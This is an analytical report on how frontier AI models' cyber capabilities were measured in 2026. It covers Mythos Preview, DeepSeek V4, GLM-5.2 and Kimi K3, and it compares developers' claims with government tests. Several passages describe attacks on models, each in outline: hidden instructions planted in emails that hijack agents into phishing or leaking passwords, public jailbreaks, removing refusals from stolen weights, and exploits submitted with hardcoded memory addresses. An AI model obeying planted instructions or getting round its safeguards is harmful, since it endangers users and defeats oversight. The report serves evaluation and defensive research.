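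Ten attempts is a small sample. Three successes in ten are compatible with a true success rate from about 7% to 65% (the exact 95% confidence interval). If the two versions of Mythos Preview were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least as wide as 3 against 6 about 37% of the time, by Fisher's exact test.

AISI's second range, Cooling Tower, provides better evidence of improvement. It simulates an attack on industrial equipment. The first version of the model could not finish it because it got stuck in the part of the network with ordinary computers, so AISI did not take the failure as proof that the model was bad at industrial attacks. The newer version was the first model to finish the range, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts.

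### Setting the claims against later evidence

Test results support the claim that Mythos Preview scores much higher than Opus 4.6 on cyber tasks, though the size of the gain depends on the test. On CyberGym, where a model has to reproduce known flaws in real software from a description, Mythos Preview scored 83% and Opus 4.6 scored 67%. Carlini and colleagues reported a far larger gap in a test of exploiting flaws in the Firefox browser, where Opus 4.6 produced two working exploits in several hundred attempts and Mythos Preview produced 181.

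According to the system card, almost all of the 181 successful Firefox exploits used the same two bugs. The test also left out the browser's process sandbox, which an attacker would normally have to get past. When Anthropic removed the two bugs and repeated the test, Mythos Preview still did better than the older models.

Anthropic ran these tests itself, and outsiders could not check most of its discoveries in April because over 99% of the flaws were still unpatched. Carlini and colleagues published cryptographic hashes of some of the reports so that others can later confirm that Anthropic already had them. Anthropic also ran the Claude models on ExploitBench, an outside benchmark of 41 known flaws in the engine that runs JavaScript in Chrome. *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) says that the benchmark's creators checked those results. Mythos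 Preview gained full control of the engine through 21 of the flaws, and no other model did so through any of them with the same scaffold.

The claim that the model was "far ahead of any other" is harder to judge. It was clearly ahead on The Last Ones in April, but by May GPT-5.5 had equalled the 3 successes in 10 of the first version of Mythos. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) attributed part of the later dispute to some people comparing GPT-5.5 with this first version, although Anthropic's partners had received a stronger one. Combining about 15 benchmarks, Epoch AI estimated that the partners' version was roughly 7 months ahead of the trend in cyber ability (90% interval: 3 to 13 months) and that GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead. A speaker for the Frontier Model Forum argued instead that the newest models were on a long-standing trend.

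Epoch AI's benchmarks mostly measure exploitation, and the evidence on Mythos Preview's ability to find new flaws is weaker. The number of serious flaws reported by 21 organisations rose after the release, reaching 262% above the 2025 average in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in credits for the search, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same funding. In curl, a heavily checked piece of networking software, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. The draft's phrase "cyber capabilities" covers both finding and exploiting flaws, so it is too vague to mark as right or wrong.

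The predicted wave of similar models had begun by May, if GPT-5.5 counts. Cheng and colleagues expected models at the level of Mythos to be widely available within 6 to 12 months, though the timing depends partly on how quickly open-weight developers catch up. In September, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1 matched or beat Mythos 5, which it had released in June. Such models were also predicted to outpace defenders, but AISI's results can't test that because its ranges had no defenders.

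Anthropic largely followed the release plan. On 7 April it announced that it would not offer Mythos Preview to the general public. It gave access to a limited set of partners who maintain important software, and restricted them to cybersecurity work. In the system card, Anthropic attributed the decision mainly to the model's cyber skills and said its safety policy had not required it. The draft had mentioned both danger and cost, and readers in March could not have known which mattered more.

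"Very expensive" is the vaguest of the claims. Carlini and colleagues later gave some costs, including less than $20,000 for a thousand runs searching the OpenBSD operating system for flaws. That is under $20 a run, which a criminal group could afford. But it doesn't show what hardware the model needs, which a thief would have to supply.

### What a draft could not have settled

Even an honest draft could not have shown an outsider how reliably the model would carry out an attack. The first version that AISI tested finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts and never finished Cooling Tower. In Anthropic's tests, however, Mythos Preview solved all 35 challenges from Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles, in each of 10 trials. AISI warned in its May report that later versions of the same model can also change the estimate.

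The cost per success has the same problem, because it is the cost of an attempt divided by the success rate. An attacker would need an average of 3.3 attempts for each success on The Last Ones at a success rate of 3 in 10, and 1.7 at 6 in 10. If those rates are accurate and attempts cost the same, the newer version halved the cost of a successful attack. Counting only the cost of the successful run is misleading. The run that found the most serious OpenBSD flaw cost under $50, but nobody could have known beforehand which of the thousand runs would find it.

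The strength of the safeguards depended partly on what Anthropic chose for each release. It monitored the April partners for misuse with probes, which are small classifiers that run on the model's internal activity. It did not block the requests that the probes flagged, because the partners needed the model for legitimate security work, but it planned to block many such requests in any general release. A reader could not have learned from a description of the model which arrangement a given user would face, and neither would apply to someone who stole the weights. Testers have to attack the model's trained refusals to find out how well they hold up.

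### Unauthorised use through a contractor

Bloomberg reported on 21 April that a handful of outsiders in a private online forum had gained access to the model that month, on the day Anthropic announced it (Arab News, *Anthropic’s Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports*, 2026). According to Quiroz-Gutierrez, one member of the group worked for an Anthropic contractor, and the group used information from an earlier leak at another company to guess where the model was hosted. Bloomberg's source said the group had used the model regularly since gaining access, though not for cybersecurity. SiliconANGLE (2026) noted that screenshots and a live demonstration supported the account.

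Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access "through one of our third-party vendor environments". It had no evidence that the access had affected its core systems or extended beyond that environment, according to The Next Web. A security executive told Fortune, without offering evidence, that if a random forum could get in, China already had. The group's success shows that limiting a model to selected companies still leaves many people who could let others in.

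Nothing in these reports suggests that the group obtained the model's weights, although Fortune's headline called the incident a leak of the model. The group could send the model requests and read its answers, which is enough to misuse it or test what it can do, but not to examine its weights for a backdoor or retrain it to remove its refusals. The model also ran on someone else's computers, whose owner could record what the group did and shut them out. But the owner would have to notice them first, and the group had reportedly been using the model for two weeks when Bloomberg published its story.

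Someone who steals the weights needs hardware to run them, but can then use the model indefinitely without anyone watching. The stolen copy doesn't change unless the thief trains it further, while people using a developer's service may get a stronger version the following month. People who only have access to the service can still attempt extraction by training a different model on the answers they save.

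## DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, 2026: developers' claims compared with government tests

Outsiders who read the leaked draft about Claude Mythos could not run the model to check Anthropic's claims. They can run an open-weight model, and in 2026 CAISI, the US government's testing body, checked two leading Chinese ones: DeepSeek's V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 from Z.ai, a Beijing company formerly called Zhipu AI. According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), it downloaded the weights of both from Hugging Face and ran them on its own cloud servers. It then compared its results with the developers' published figures.

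CAISI's tests of these two models are the closest public counterpart to testing a captured model. Neither company had to cooperate, and neither could watch the tests, change the model or put filters around it. CAISI avoided the developers' services and warned that tests run through them might give different results, particularly on security and safeguards. CAISI also worked about as fast as an emergency might demand. V4 became available on 23 April, according to ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek V4*, and CAISI published its findings on 1 May. It finished its longer GLM-5.2 assessment 22 days after that model came out.

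These releases differ from a theft mainly because both developers wanted people to run their models. They published recommended settings, prompts and test scores, some of which the maker of a closed model might keep private.

### Two months behind, or eight

V4 Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters and uses 49 billion of them for each token. DeepSeek's technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), gives scores on 22 tests, most of them public. CAISI (2026) judged that, by these scores, V4 was about as capable as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old. In CAISI's own tests, V4 performed about as well as GPT-5, which was eight months old.

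CAISI inferred the two-month figure from the scores. DeepSeek wrote that V4 trailed the best models by "approximately 3 to 6 months", based on reasoning tests. *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, describes that as broadly consistent with estimates of a seven-month American lead. ChinaTalk thought the gap felt wider than DeepSeek admitted. The disagreement about V4's overall standing is therefore smaller than the two-month and eight-month figures suggest, and the individual scores are more informative.

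| Test | V4, DeepSeek's figure | V4, CAISI's figure | Opus 4.6, CAISI's figure | GPT-5.5, CAISI's figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science questions, public) | 90.1% | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairs to real software, public) | 80.6% | 74% | 79% | 81% |
| FrontierScience (olympiad and research problems, public) | None | 74% | 72% | 79% |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language, held-out) | None | 44% | 60% | 78% |
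| ARC-AGI-2 semi-private (abstract puzzles, held-out) | None | 46% | 63% | 79% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking puzzles from a training platform) | None | 32% (estimate) | 46% | 71% |

DeepSeek's and CAISI's scores for V4 agree on GPQA-Diamond, but on SWE-bench Verified CAISI's is about 7 points lower. CAISI says its scores on this test tend to be lower than other people's, probably because of differences in prompts, scaffolds and token limits. But its score for Opus 4.6 is only about 2 points below the one in DeepSeek's table. The standard error on V4's score is 2.8 points, so chance could account for V4's larger gap.

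PortBench is a test that CAISI built and keeps private. The model has to rewrite a command-line program in a different programming language, and hidden checks measure how much of the new version works. GPT-5.5 beat V4 by 34 points, a gap too large to be due to chance given standard errors of 2.6 and 5.4 points. The ARC-AGI-2 puzzles come from the ARC Prize Foundation, which is not part of the government. They are "semi-private" because a few third parties may have seen them.

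The hacking score is the least reliable figure in the table because CAISI ran V4 on only some of the 285 puzzles and estimated the full score with a statistical model.

### How CAISI turns scores into months

The statistical model comes from item response theory, a method for marking exams. CAISI treats AI models as students and benchmark tasks as exam questions. Each model has an ability θ and each task has a difficulty δ. The probability that the model solves the task is

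p = σ(θ − δ), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ)

A model solves a task half the time when its ability equals the task's difficulty. CAISI estimated all the abilities and difficulties together from the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks. This accounts for differences in which tasks the models attempted, since half marks on hard tasks imply a higher ability than half marks on easy ones. CAISI gave equal weight to five domains (cyber, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics) and to each benchmark within a domain.

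CAISI reports ability on a scale where every 400 points multiplies the odds of success, p/(1 − p), by ten. V4 scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. If V4 solves a task half the time, its odds are 1 to 1. GPT-5.5's 460-point lead multiplies those odds by 10^(460/400), or about 14.1, so its probability of success is 14.1/15.1, or about 93%.

The same 460 points look very different on easier and harder tasks.

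| V4 solves the task | GPT-5.5 solves the task | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| 10% of the time | 61% of the time | 51 points |
| 50% of the time | 93% of the time | 43 points |
| 90% of the time | 99% of the time | 9 points |

When every model scores above 90% on a test, the test can no longer separate them well, even if nobody has cheated. This is one reason V4 can look nearly level with its rivals on GPQA-Diamond and far behind on PortBench.

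CAISI then plotted the abilities against release dates and fitted a trend line to each country's leading models. The American line reached each level about eight months before the Chinese one.

The margin of error on each score is 28 points either way. If the two errors are independent, GPT-5.5's success rate in the worked example lies between about 92% and 95%. These margins account for chance in the results but not for the choice of tests, which matters a good deal here. When CAISI evaluated another Chinese model, Kimi K2 Thinking, in late 2025, it published GPT-5's scores on four of the tests it later used for V4. V4 scored higher on all four, with 90% against 87% on GPQA-Diamond, 74% against 63% on SWE-bench Verified, and leads of 4 or 5 points on two mathematics tests. Unless CAISI changed its set-up in between, the other tests, including the ones that outsiders can't see, must have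 brought V4's overall score down to GPT-5's level.

A single ability score also hides a model's strengths and weaknesses. CAISI's formula gives a model with a higher score a better chance of success on every task. Opus 4.6 scored 199 points more than V4, yet V4 did slightly better on FrontierScience and on all three mathematics tests. *A four-axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* addresses this problem by giving each model four abilities. *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* (2026) cautions that AI benchmark data often differ from the data that item response theory normally handles.

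The research group Epoch AI also uses item response theory for its capabilities index, according to its *Methodology*. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) argue for explicit statistical models of benchmark results because they give better estimates of uncertainty and show how hard each question is, though they were writing for the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), CAISI's parent agency.

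### Contamination and selective reporting

V4 may have seen the public test questions during training, a problem called contamination. This can happen without intent to cheat, because people discuss public benchmarks online and developers train on huge amounts of web text. V4's results are consistent with contamination, since it came close to the frontier on public tests but fell well short on both held-out ones.

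V4's scores could also arise without contamination. CAISI ran the same tests on GPT-5.4 mini, a smaller and cheaper OpenAI model, and got almost the same pattern: 73% on SWE-bench Verified, 87% on GPQA-Diamond, 74% on FrontierScience and 41% on PortBench. A model somewhat below the frontier may simply score this way on a mix of easy and hard tests. The hacking puzzle results also fit poorly with contamination, because V4 did badly even though CAISI took the puzzles from a public training platform. Researchers could test for contamination by writing new questions as hard as those in GPQA-Diamond and checking whether V4's score drops more than its rivals' scores.

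Selective reporting is a separate problem, because a developer can measure everything honestly and still publish only the tests that suit its model. DeepSeek did publish some results in which V4 clearly trailed. V4 scored 57.9% on a test of factual knowledge where Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 75.6%, and 38.3% against 60.9% on a very hard mathematics test. DeepSeek also could not have reported a score on PortBench, because CAISI keeps the questions private. But the tests DeepSeek chose left out the kind of hard agent work on which CAISI found V4 weakest.

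Developers also copy each other's numbers, which can make a claim look better supported than it is. Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.2-FP8*, lists scores for V4, and at least seven of them match DeepSeek's own figures to the decimal place. Z.ai probably took these from DeepSeek's report, so the model card doesn't independently confirm them.

### GLM-5.2: what Z.ai claimed and what CAISI found

CAISI listed Z.ai's claims about GLM-5.2 next to its own findings. Z.ai had published no results on three of the four subjects.

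| Subject | Z.ai's claim | CAISI's finding |
|---|---|---|
| Overall capability | Strongest open model on standard coding tests, and between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 at similar token use | Probably the most capable open-weight model at its release, similar to GPT-5.2 from December 2025 |
| Cyber capability | None | Similar to Opus 4.6 from February 2026, and below GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 |
| Agent security | None | No successful hijacking with public attacks, and more resistance to tailored attacks than other open-weight models |
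| Safeguards | None | Refused most openly malicious cyber requests but never refused to develop exploits, and answered more sensitive biology questions than American models |

**Overall capability.** Z.ai's claim about Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 in its release post, *GLM-5.2* (2026), concerns how well the models work as programming agents when they use similar numbers of tokens, not their overall capability. Even in programming, GLM-5.2 scored 42% on PortBench, where the older Opus 4.6 had scored 60%. CAISI gave all the models the same token budget, so the test fits the terms of the claim fairly well, but it covers only one kind of programming.

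GLM-5.2's lead over other open-weight models was narrow in CAISI's results. It beat V4 by a point or two on SWE-bench Verified and the two science tests and trailed it by two points on PortBench, all within the margin of error. The lead was clearer on a composite index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* reports index scores of 51 for GLM-5.2, 44 for V4 and 56 for Opus 4.8.

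**Cyber capability.** Z.ai's documents didn't report GLM-5.2's cyber capability, so readers could only guess at it from the programming scores. CAISI tested it with the hacking puzzles and ExploitBench, the set of 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine on which Anthropic had tested Mythos Preview. For each flaw, a model can earn up to 16 flags, from reproducing a crash to running code of its choice. GLM-5.2 earned 21% of all available flags, against 38% for Opus 4.8, 41% for GPT-5.5 and 57% for Mythos Preview. Because partial progress counts, GLM-5.2's score doesn't mean that it fully exploited a fifth of the flaws.

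On the hacking puzzles, GLM-5.2 scored 39%, Opus 4.8 scored 48% and GPT-5.5 scored 71%. CAISI fitted a separate scoring model to the cyber results and placed GLM-5.2 near Opus 4.6, which was four months old. In overall ability, GLM-5.2 was level with a six-month-old model. The shorter lag is the better guide to cyberattack risk, because an overall score would have made GLM-5.2 look less dangerous than it was.

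CAISI tests agent security by putting the model to work in a simulated office with emails, calendar entries and documents, and hiding an attacker's instructions in them. It tried 31 publicly known attacks, chose the most effective one for each model in each situation, and measured its success on new cases. None of these attacks hijacked GLM-5.2. CAISI also used an automated system to search for attacks tailored to each model. GLM-5.2 resisted these for longer than the other open-weight models did, but not for as long as the American closed models.

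The tailored attacks are the more realistic test, although CAISI tried them with only one malicious task and one delivery method. Testing only with known attacks can make a model seem more secure than it is. In earlier hijacking tests, CAISI found that an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet resisted previously tested attacks much better than its predecessor did, but new attacks designed for the upgraded model succeeded far more often than the old ones.

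The GLM-5.2 result still contrasts sharply with CAISI's September 2025 findings on three older DeepSeek models. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reported that agents built on the most secure of them, R1-0528, were on average 12 times more likely than leading American models to follow planted instructions. In the simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away users' passwords. The GLM-5.2 result shows that not every Chinese open-weight model is easy to hijack, but the two results don't measure progress over time, because GLM-5.2 comes from a different company and CAISI may have changed its attacks since 2025.

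CAISI wrote 30 cyber requests with an openly malicious purpose. GLM-5.2 refused most of them, even with the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks, and the jailbreaks tended to make its answers less detailed. In 2025, DeepSeek's R1-0528 had complied with 94% of such requests under a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for American models. However, GLM-5.2 never refused when CAISI gave it ten ExploitBench tasks, which require a working exploit but don't mention a crime, so a criminal could get help with the same work by leaving out the reason for it.

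In biology, GLM-5.2 answered fewer sensitive questions than the other Chinese models but many more than the American ones, and in more detail. CAISI scored whether the model answered and how much relevant detail it gave, but did not check whether the answers were correct. The results therefore show how willing GLM-5.2 is to answer, but are weak evidence of how much it would help someone trying to make a weapon.

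The American models also had an advantage in these tests because CAISI left their system-level safeguards on, while GLM-5.2 had none. The results fairly reflect what an ordinary user of each model would face, but they don't apply to a stolen American model, because the thief would not get those safeguards. CAISI also pointed out that people who run GLM-5.2 themselves can remove its refusals, so the tests give only a lower limit on how easy it is to misuse.

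### What the testers still needed from the developers

CAISI could ignore the developers' opinions of their models, but it still needed their instructions for running them. DeepSeek's scores for V4 at different levels of reasoning effort show how much the choice of settings can affect results.

| Test | Reasoning off | High effort | Maximum effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics competition (HMMT, February 2026) | 31.7% | 94.0% | 95.2% |
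| GPQA-Diamond | 72.9% | 89.1% | 90.1% |
| Command-line work (Terminal-Bench 2.0) | 59.1% | 63.3% | 67.9% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 73.6% | 79.4% | 80.6% |

An assessor who captured V4 without its documents and ran it with reasoning off would wrongly conclude that it was poor at competition mathematics. The same mistake would lower its software repair results much less, so a good result on one test would not prove that the settings were right for the others. CAISI used the developers' recommended settings for reasoning effort, context length, answer length, system prompt and output randomness.

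Prompts can also affect scores. Z.ai's model card gives a short instruction for mathematics tests, which asks the model for an explanation, an exact answer and its confidence in that answer. Without it, GLM-5.2's mathematics scores fell by 5 to 10%. The instruction gives no hints for solving the problems. It may help because an automatic marker can find the answer more easily, or because Z.ai used a similar format in training, but CAISI did not give a reason. With the instruction, GLM-5.2 scored 98.6% on one set of olympiad-style problems, slightly ahead of V4. A 5 to 10% drop would have lowered that score to roughly 89 to 94% and made GLM-5.2 appear weaker than V4 at mathematics.

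A tester can check its set-up by reproducing a developer's published scores, even if it doesn't trust them. On GPQA-Diamond, CAISI got 90% for V4, compared with the 90.1% DeepSeek had reported, and 91.4% for GLM-5.2, compared with Z.ai's 91.2%. It also reproduced Z.ai's score on the 2026 edition of AIME, an American mathematics competition. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 with 8-bit weights, as Z.ai seems to do for its own customers, so it also needed these comparisons to check that the lower precision had not damaged the model.

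Reproducing a developer's GPQA-Diamond score is a limited check. The standard error is about 2 points, so the check would reveal a badly wrong setting but might miss one that lowered the score by a point or two. The model also answers the questions without tools, so the check can't confirm that an agent's tools and memory work properly. V4 passed it but still scored about 7 points below DeepSeek's figure on SWE-bench Verified. The check also can't detect contamination, because a model that memorised the answers will reproduce its inflated score whoever runs the test.

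The developers' documents also contained small inconsistencies. Z.ai's code repository, *GLM-5.2 & GLM-5.1 & GLM-5*, lists GLM-5.2 at 744 billion parameters, while its model card page lists 753 billion. The repository gives the previous model, GLM-5.1, a score of 62.0 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, while the release post gives it 63.5. An assessor who has the weights can count the parameters, but GLM-5.1's score is harder to resolve without rerunning the test.

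### Objections to CAISI's tests

Two of the three largest gaps between V4 and GPT-5.5 came from tests that CAISI had built. One of these, PortBench, is not public, so outsiders can't check whether its tasks are fair or happen to suit the way American models write code. Held-out tests are kept secret on purpose, though, and CAISI has promised a fuller description. The ARC-AGI-2 result also gives CAISI's findings some support, because the puzzles come from an independent organisation and the gap was nearly as large.

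The held-out tests may not be fully private. CAISI ran the Chinese models on its own servers but reached the American ones through cloud services, whose operators could in principle have kept the questions and used them in training. Nothing suggests that any of them did.

CAISI is also part of a government that has an interest in the results. The White House's AI Action Plan directs it to evaluate Chinese models, and it belongs to the Commerce Department, whose secretary, Howard Lutnick, responded to the 2025 results by declaring that "American AI dominates". He also called reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted". CAISI's choices therefore deserve close scrutiny, but several of its findings favored Chinese models. It reported that V4 was cheaper to use than GPT-5.4 mini on 5 of 7 benchmarks, whereas in 2025 it had found that DeepSeek's models cost more than comparable American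 ones. It also called GLM-5.2 probably the most capable open-weight model at its release, and reported that the model did well on hijacking tests.

The choice of scaffold is open to more technical criticism. According to the Stanford AIMS Lab, performance in agent tests depends as much on the scaffold as on the model. CAISI used the same simple agent program for V4 and its American rivals, while DeepSeek had tested V4 in its own framework, with up to 500 steps per task. Similar differences arose in 2025, when DeepSeek reported higher software engineering scores than CAISI did. Researchers attributed this to agent set-ups, token budgets and randomness, among other things, according to Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns*.

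The choice of scaffold can change which of two models scores higher. In Z.ai's results for Terminal-Bench 2.1, Opus 4.8 led GLM-5.2 by 85 to 81.0 when both used the same scaffold. With the "best reported" scaffold for each model, GLM-5.2 led by 82.7 to 78.9.

A common scaffold is a sensible choice for ranking models, since otherwise a model might rank first because it had the best scaffold. But an attacker with a captured model can use whichever scaffold works best, so CAISI's scores are lower bounds on what the attacker could do with it.

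CAISI's main answer to the charge of bias is that it committed to its benchmarks in advance. If so, it could not have dropped tests on which V4 did well, but this does not show that the original choice was neutral. ARC-AGI-2 was the only abstract reasoning test CAISI listed for V4, and abstract reasoning counted for a fifth of the weight, so including that test probably widened the gap noticeably.

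In July, CAISI also changed its set of benchmarks, leaving out ARC-AGI-2 and adding ExploitBench. The drop from an eight-month lag for V4 to a six-month lag for GLM-5.2 therefore doesn't show that Chinese developers were catching up. CAISI could make its commitment easier to verify by publishing a dated list of benchmarks before each evaluation, along with cryptographic hashes of the private questions. Anthropic published hashes of this kind for its reports of unpatched flaws.

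## Kimi K3, 2026: a rapid test against one threat

After its broad assessment of GLM-5.2, CAISI assessed the next leading Chinese model, Kimi K3, more quickly and more narrowly. Moonshot AI released K3 on 16 July 2026 and said it would publish the weights by 27 July. On 23 July, the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported only on how much K3 could do in a cyberattack.

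The two agencies found that K3 was well behind the best American models in how useful it would be to an attacker. It had already scored close to Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on popular benchmarks, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* (2026), so a reader who knew only those scores might have expected it to be nearly as useful.

### Turning a threat into a test

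"How dangerous is K3?" is too broad a question to test. Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) describes how developers narrow it by specifying the attacker and his tools, skills and resources, then tracing the steps of the attack to identify where he most needs help. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* (2026), from the Washington research institute CSIS, adds that the assessor should record what the attacker could already do without the model and what obstacles he would still face with it.

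To turn this into a test, an assessor has to specify the attacker, the access assumed, the task, the measure of success and the budget. Suppose the threat is a criminal with little training who has bought a login to a small firm's network and will use K3 to steal its customer database. The model should start inside the network and get no expert hints, because the criminal couldn't give any. It succeeds only if it gets the data, and a convincing description of how to get them doesn't count. The budget should be roughly what such a criminal would spend. If the attacker is a state's hacking team instead, an expert should guide the model and the budget should be much larger, so the result may differ even though the weights are the same.

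The agencies' two main tests of K3 fit this scheme as follows.

| | ExploitBench | The Last Ones |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker | Someone who knows about a flaw and leaves the work to the model | Someone who leaves the whole attack to the model |
| Access assumed | The flawed program, its source code and the patch that fixes it | A foothold in a company network |
| Task | Build the most powerful exploit possible | Steal data from a protected database |
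| Measure of success | Share of 16 capability flags earned | Steps completed out of 32, and complete runs |
| Budget | 300 turns per attempt | 100 million tokens per attempt |

A general benchmark leaves most of these entries blank. A test of science questions involves no attacker and no target, so its score can't show whether the model would get through a network. The score may correlate with that ability across many models, but a single model can depart far from the pattern, as K3 does.

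Cyber scores can mislead in the same way if they come from the wrong test. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, scored 84.5% on CyberGym in August, ahead of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, but trailed both on ExploitBench. These are Z.ai's own figures. CyberGym mainly checks whether a model can make a flawed program crash, while ExploitBench measures how much control the model can gain afterwards. The ExploitBench result is therefore more relevant to the risk of criminals turning published patches into working attacks.

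Some testers therefore use several kinds of test on one model. The security firm Irregular ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers and tested it on short technical tasks, multi-stage attack scenarios and open-ended searches for flaws in real software. The model did best on the short tasks, according to Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*.

Even a realistic test may not match the threat a decision depends on. One of Meta's danger thresholds, which the Forum lists, is the automated takeover of a company-sized network that follows best security practices, such as full patching. The Last Ones, by contrast, has no defenders and contains a deliberate route to the database. A model that fails it is therefore probably below Meta's threshold, but completing it isn't enough to show that a model has crossed that threshold.

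### What the agencies could test in a week

The agencies ran only a selective set of cyber tests, which they attributed to "the specifics of Kimi K3's hosting setup" without elaborating. CAISI usually downloads the weights of Chinese models and runs them on its own servers, but Moonshot had not yet published K3's. One difficulty may have been keeping test questions private, because a company that hosts a model can read what testers send to it.

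An assessor with captured weights would instead have to find hardware and get the model to run properly on it, which could take up much of the week. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, so at 8 bits per weight it needs about 2.8 terabytes of memory just to load. That is the combined memory of about 20 Nvidia H200 processors, one of the types CAISI used for GLM-5.2.

CAISI normally combines many cyber tasks into one ability score, using the same statistical model as for GLM-5.2, but it had to estimate K3's score from ExploitBench alone. The agencies therefore gave K3 a wider margin of error than the other models. Such a margin mainly reflects the small number of tasks, and it can't correct the score if K3 is better or worse at exploits than at other cyber work.

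GLM-5.2 trailed Opus 4.8 by 17 points on ExploitBench but by only 9 on CAISI's hacking puzzles, so a test of exploits alone would probably have made it look further behind than it was. If K3 has a similar profile, its overall score is too low. AISI said it would run its broader set of tests on K3 once the weights were released, but no result seems to have appeared.

K3 attempted exploit development and offensive operations, and its safeguards did not hinder the tests. GLM-5.2 had also worked on exploits without objection, though it refused most openly criminal requests. The agencies didn't report how K3 responds to such requests.

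The agencies switched off the American models' system-level safeguards. This made the test the right comparison for a stolen model, because it compared what the models can do rather than what an ordinary customer could get from them.

### How ExploitBench measures an exploit

In *ExploitBench*, Lee and Brumley (2026) object to tests that count a crash as a successful attack. Crashing a program is much easier than taking control of it, and a test that records only crashes can't show where a model gets stuck. They therefore divided an attack into 16 flags, grouped in five tiers. The target is V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, with its normal defences on.

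| Tier | Flags | What the model has to demonstrate | Score if it earns every flag up to here |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 2 | Its code reaches the faulty part of V8 | 13% |
| Triggering | 3 | The flaw causes a failure that the patch prevents | 31% |
| Engine primitives | 4 | Controlled access to memory inside V8's sandbox | 56% |
| General primitives | 5 | Controlled access to memory outside the sandbox | 88% |
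| Control | 2 | Redirecting the program and running code of the attacker's choice | 100% |

The grader tests each exploit rather than relying on what the model claims to have done. To check whether a model can read memory, for example, it hides a random number that the exploit must return. It repeats the check three times with new numbers and locations, and awards the flag only if the exploit succeeds every time. When Lee and Brumley audited 615 runs, they found 429 submissions with hardcoded memory addresses, which had earned no credit because the addresses changed between rounds.

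The models differed sharply in their ability to turn a crash into control. Lee and Brumley gave nine models three attempts at each of the 41 flaws and counted anything achieved in any attempt. Mythos Preview gained full code execution on 18 flaws. The other eight models never did, although each reached the faulty code in at least 38 cases. In one case, Mythos Preview completed an attack that Lee and the developer of an earlier exploit for the same flaw had privately dismissed as too complex to work reliably.

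The scaffold had some effect too. GPT-5.5 gained code execution on one flaw when it ran in OpenAI's own command-line program, after narrowly failing to do so in the benchmark's plain scaffold. Each attempt also cost about $10 instead of $51. Automatic reminders to submit work and keep going raised the number of flaws on which GPT-5.5 reached the third tier from 13 to 22, but they cut Gemini 3.1 Pro's from 16 to 8, partly because more of its runs ended in technical errors. An assessor who tries only one set-up could therefore miss much of what a model can do.

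Lee and Brumley limit attempts by turns, each one round of thinking and one tool call, because a spending limit would penalise models with expensive providers. This is sensible for comparing models, but an attacker has to pay, so a threat assessment should also report the cost. The rule for ending an attempt is another part of the budget. *Stopping Is Not the Limit* (2026) uses ExploitBench to compare runs that end when the model decides to stop with runs that continue from a summary of the model's earlier work.

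The benchmark also leaves out parts of a real attack. The model gets the patch, so it doesn't have to discover the flaw. It also doesn't have to hide from security software or make the exploit work on machines whose exact software version is unknown.

### K3's results

The joint assessment compared K3 with the strongest American models and with GLM-5.2, until then the most cyber-capable open-weight model. The American ExploitBench score comes from The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, as the assessment's text doesn't give it.

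| Measure | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Strongest American models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32% | 24% | 76% |
| Flaws with full code execution | 0 of 41 | Not stated | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average steps on The Last Ones | 17 of 32 | 11 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 |
| Complete runs of The Last Ones | 1 of 10 | Not stated | 6 and 7 of 10 for the top two |

K3's 32% is about what a model would score by triggering every flaw and getting no further, as the table of tiers shows. For someone worried about browser attacks, the zero in the second row is more informative than the percentage. It doesn't prove that K3 can never succeed, because by the rule of thumb for tests with no successes, 0 in 41 rules out only success rates above about 7% on flaws of this kind, and the agencies didn't retrain the model or report trying other scaffolds. But the difference between 0 and 20 of 41 is far too large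 to be due to chance.

CAISI has published two scores for GLM-5.2, 21.4% on 8 July and 24% in the K3 assessment two weeks later, and neither document explains the difference. The first score has a standard error of 0.9 points. If the second has a similar one, chance would produce a gap this wide less than 5% of the time, so a change in the set-up or the scoring is more likely. CAISI may have combined repeated attempts differently, since counting the best of several gives a higher score than averaging them. The gap is small next to the American lead, but it is about a third of K3's lead over GLM-5.2, so it is safest to compare the two models using the later figures, which appeared together.

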